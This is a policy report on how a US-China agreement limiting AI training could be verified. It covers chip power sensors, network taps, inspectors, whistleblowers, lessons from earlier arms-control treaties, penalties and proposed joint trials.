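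Separate devices could monitor the chips already in use. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23 hours. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of forbidden training, and some disguises cut their success rate to below half. Kimpson's detector learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds.

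It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few for a reliable rate, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore alarms from single chips and look for thousands of chips raising alarms together, and a cheat could try to stay below the inspectors' threshold.

The owner can also corrupt the recording of permitted work that the detector learns from. When Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to a 28-minute recording used to set the alarm level, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training, and nothing showed that it had stopped working. The experiment used a tiny model on a single chip and did not test an owner who adapts the disguise to the detector. It also did not cover training in which a model learns from answers it has just generated, which looks much more like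 ordinary use.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes putting taps on every cable that enters or leaves a data centre. The taps store hashes of everything that passes, and an auditor can later demand the original data and check it against the hashes. A secretly trained model could not be sent out by cable without leaving a trace, but the owner could still carry it out on a disk or use it inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues think a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

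### Inspectors, whistleblowers and the time available

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that many of the best technical methods of verification are not yet feasible, but that physical access to data centres can often replace them. Inspectors stationed at a data centre can count the chips, install cameras, compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms, and have the power cut if the owner cannot explain what the chips are doing.

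Employees could also report violations. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and any of them might talk. Money encourages people to report, and Wasil and colleagues cite an American programme that pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and paid $83 million in one case against the bank Merrill Lynch. But a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret state project would risk prison or worse, and an American engineer might too. If AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

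| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | In use | Miss small or hidden sites |
| Inspections | Ready | States must admit the inspectors |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready | Fear and loyalty |
| Chip registry and location checks | Need engineering but no new science | Chips already sold |
| Power sensors and network taps | Early tests | Untested against a determined state |
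| Meters built into chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread | Owners can tamper with them |

The last row comes from an estimate, cited by Ansari, that built-in meters would be common only between 2032 and 2034 if chip companies started now. Amodei expects the contest to be settled by 2030 at the latest. A treaty meant to matter before then would have to rely on inspectors, informants and devices attached to existing chips. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July also think the tools for a deliberate slowdown do not yet exist.

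### Why weapons are harder

Inspectors would find little to count in AI weapons. The Russian V2U drone reportedly chooses its own targets using one small Nvidia module, so limits on data centres would not affect it. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the record of a workshop, notes that software spreads easily and evades monitoring, which is why most proposals concentrate on hardware.

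A drone may wait for a pilot's order or choose its own target depending on a setting, which its owner can change minutes after the inspectors leave. Inspectors could at least identify a drone with no radio or cable link as autonomous, because nobody could control it after launch. But a link does not prove that a person controls the drone. Armies would also refuse to show their code, since an enemy who knew how a drone recognises a tank could disguise its tanks.

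Governments might do better to check approvals afterwards. An army could record who approved each attack, what evidence the officer saw and how long the decision took, then give a neutral body a hash of the record. Investigators could later use the hash to check whether the record had been altered. This would help settle disputes like the one over Israel's Lavender targeting system, provided the original record was accurate and the army agreed to release it. The United States and China are far from adopting such an arrangement.

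### What happened to earlier treaties

| Treaty and year it took effect | What other states could check | Who broke it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Nuclear material at declared sites | Iraq and North Korea, among others | Iraq lost its programme after the 1991 war; North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | Almost nothing, as it has no inspectors | Soviet Union | Russia admitted the programme in 1992 and suffered no penalty |
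| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1988 | Destruction of missiles, bases and factory gates, until 2001 | Russia, by building a banned missile | The United States accused it in 2014 and left in 2019 |
| New START, 2011 | Up to 18 inspections a year | Russia, by refusing to resume inspections in 2022 | The treaty expired in 2026 |

Iraq passed inspections of its declared nuclear material while secretly working on a bomb. States responded in 1997 with stronger inspection rules, which let the IAEA look beyond declared sites in countries that accept them. An AI treaty that covered only declared data centres would have the same weakness as the earlier nuclear rules. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, so governments would have to keep spying on each other even with a good treaty.

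The Soviet biological weapons programme shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers. It employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments learned its true scale only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, about 15 years after it began. A secret AI project could employ far fewer people, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

Inspections still achieved a good deal. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the INF Treaty and watched each other do it. Shavit credits the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with helping to keep the number of nuclear-armed countries to nine. AI training runs are harder to verify than missiles, which are large and easy to count, because a permitted run and a forbidden one may differ only in length or data.

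### What inspections and joint research could give away

Inspections thorough enough to detect cheating may also let inspectors steal secrets, the most valuable of which are the models' parameters and training methods. Baker and colleagues suggest a small computing centre guarded by both sides. The inspecting state would supply the computers so that it could trust the result, and the host would control everything that leaves the centre, releasing little more than a yes or no. Shavit proposes removing the storage from chips selected for inspection and sending them to a neutral site, so that foreign inspectors need not enter the data centre.

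The sensors could contain spying equipment, so each side would have to examine the design, take apart a random sample and keep the devices off the internet. Declaring the locations of data centres would also give an enemy a list of targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their missile bases were.

Joint research raises the same worry, and Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask which subjects rivals could share. Verification is probably among the safest, because it requires little knowledge of how to build a better model, and both sides must understand a verification device before they will trust it. Definitions of an incident and common ways of reporting test results are also fairly safe. It is riskier to share tests of whether a model can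 help make biological weapons, since a good set of questions and answers is partly a manual, or the methods testers use to get past a model's safeguards. Alignment research falls in between, because a method that makes AI more obedient makes it safer but also more effective as a weapon.

Some of this work has begun. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, calls for research on verification that both countries can trust. The Center for American Progress argued in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* that the two governments should use their September talks to define urgent safety concerns and share research. Singer and colleagues think such contacts could also show each country which safety practices the other really follows. That may reduce mistrust, but it would increase it if one side turned out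 to be doing very little.

### Penalties and states left outside

The IAEA reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia all have vetoes, so an AI treaty could not rely on the Council to punish any of them. Baker and colleagues list the other options as sanctions, export controls, loss of shared benefits, cyber or military attack, and ceasing to comply in return. When the evidence is ambiguous, they propose first asking for an explanation, then demanding closer inspection, and then demanding a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips.

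If the United States or China broke the limit on training, the most credible penalty would be for the other to resume training. This works only if inspectors catch the violation early. China would lose a month if it found out within a month that an American company had broken the limit, but it might never catch up if it found out after two years. Quick detection therefore reduces the risk of being the only side to hold back, which matters as much as trust in a stag hunt.

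Engineers have also proposed chips that enforce the rules themselves. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip needs a regularly renewed licence and drops to 1% of its normal performance without one. China would not accept chips that Washington could switch off. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip might solve this problem, but nobody has built such a system.

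States outside the agreement could do little at first, because the United States and China together have about 82% of the AI compute sold since 2022, and an outsider would need chips from one of their supply chains. A modest number of chips might be enough, however. If the nearly 9,000 chips that reached Russia through an Indian company were all H100s, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 11 months. Outsiders could also rent chips to a company from a member state, as Malaysian data centres have done with Chinese firms. The United States and China would therefore have to deny chips to countries that refused to join, and China would have to give up selling Huawei's chips to them just as it was trying to build an export market.

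### Evaluators inside American companies

Some members of Congress want independent checks on U.S. AI companies. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes provisions on independent verification and whistleblowers. Another draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

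Such evaluators would not verify anything for China, because Beijing would have no reason to believe people who work for Washington. They would still help, because Washington cannot credibly promise restraint or warn of incidents if it doesn't know what its own companies are doing. Anthropic removed the most informative evidence from METR's public report, but a law could require companies to show government evaluators everything, even if the public never saw it. For an agreement with China, American evaluators would matter most if Beijing placed its own evaluators in Chinese laboratories and the two groups then compared methods.

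### A trial that would settle the question

Small trials are under way. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot on a rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Both companies hope to supply this technology, so the independent team's work is more valuable than the companies' own claims. The Institute for Progress wants the American government and industry to go further, with prizes, shared test sites and a fully verifiable data centre.

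None of these trials would show whether the method works between rivals. Amodo points to a better model, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of such tests, but had not ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to check compliance. They ratified it in 1990.

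An AI version could use one working data centre in the United States and one in China, each with at least 1,000 chips and no secret models. For several months, American inspectors would monitor the Chinese site and Chinese inspectors the American one. Each host would try to hide training runs, knowing exactly how the sensors work and having a chance to corrupt the recordings used to train them. A neutral referee would know when the host had cheated. The test would show that known data centres can be checked if the inspectors caught nine in ten hidden runs before they finished, with few enough false alarms to investigate each one and no leak of material the hosts had marked as secret. If a competent host could regularly hide training runs from the inspectors, a limit on training would have to rely on permanent inspectors or wait for better chips.

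Finding hidden data centres requires a different test, which a government can run alone. It could set up clusters of 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 chips in disguised buildings on its own territory, then ask its intelligence analysts to find them using only the kinds of information they could collect in a foreign country. The smallest cluster the analysts reliably found would indicate how low a limit negotiators could enforce.
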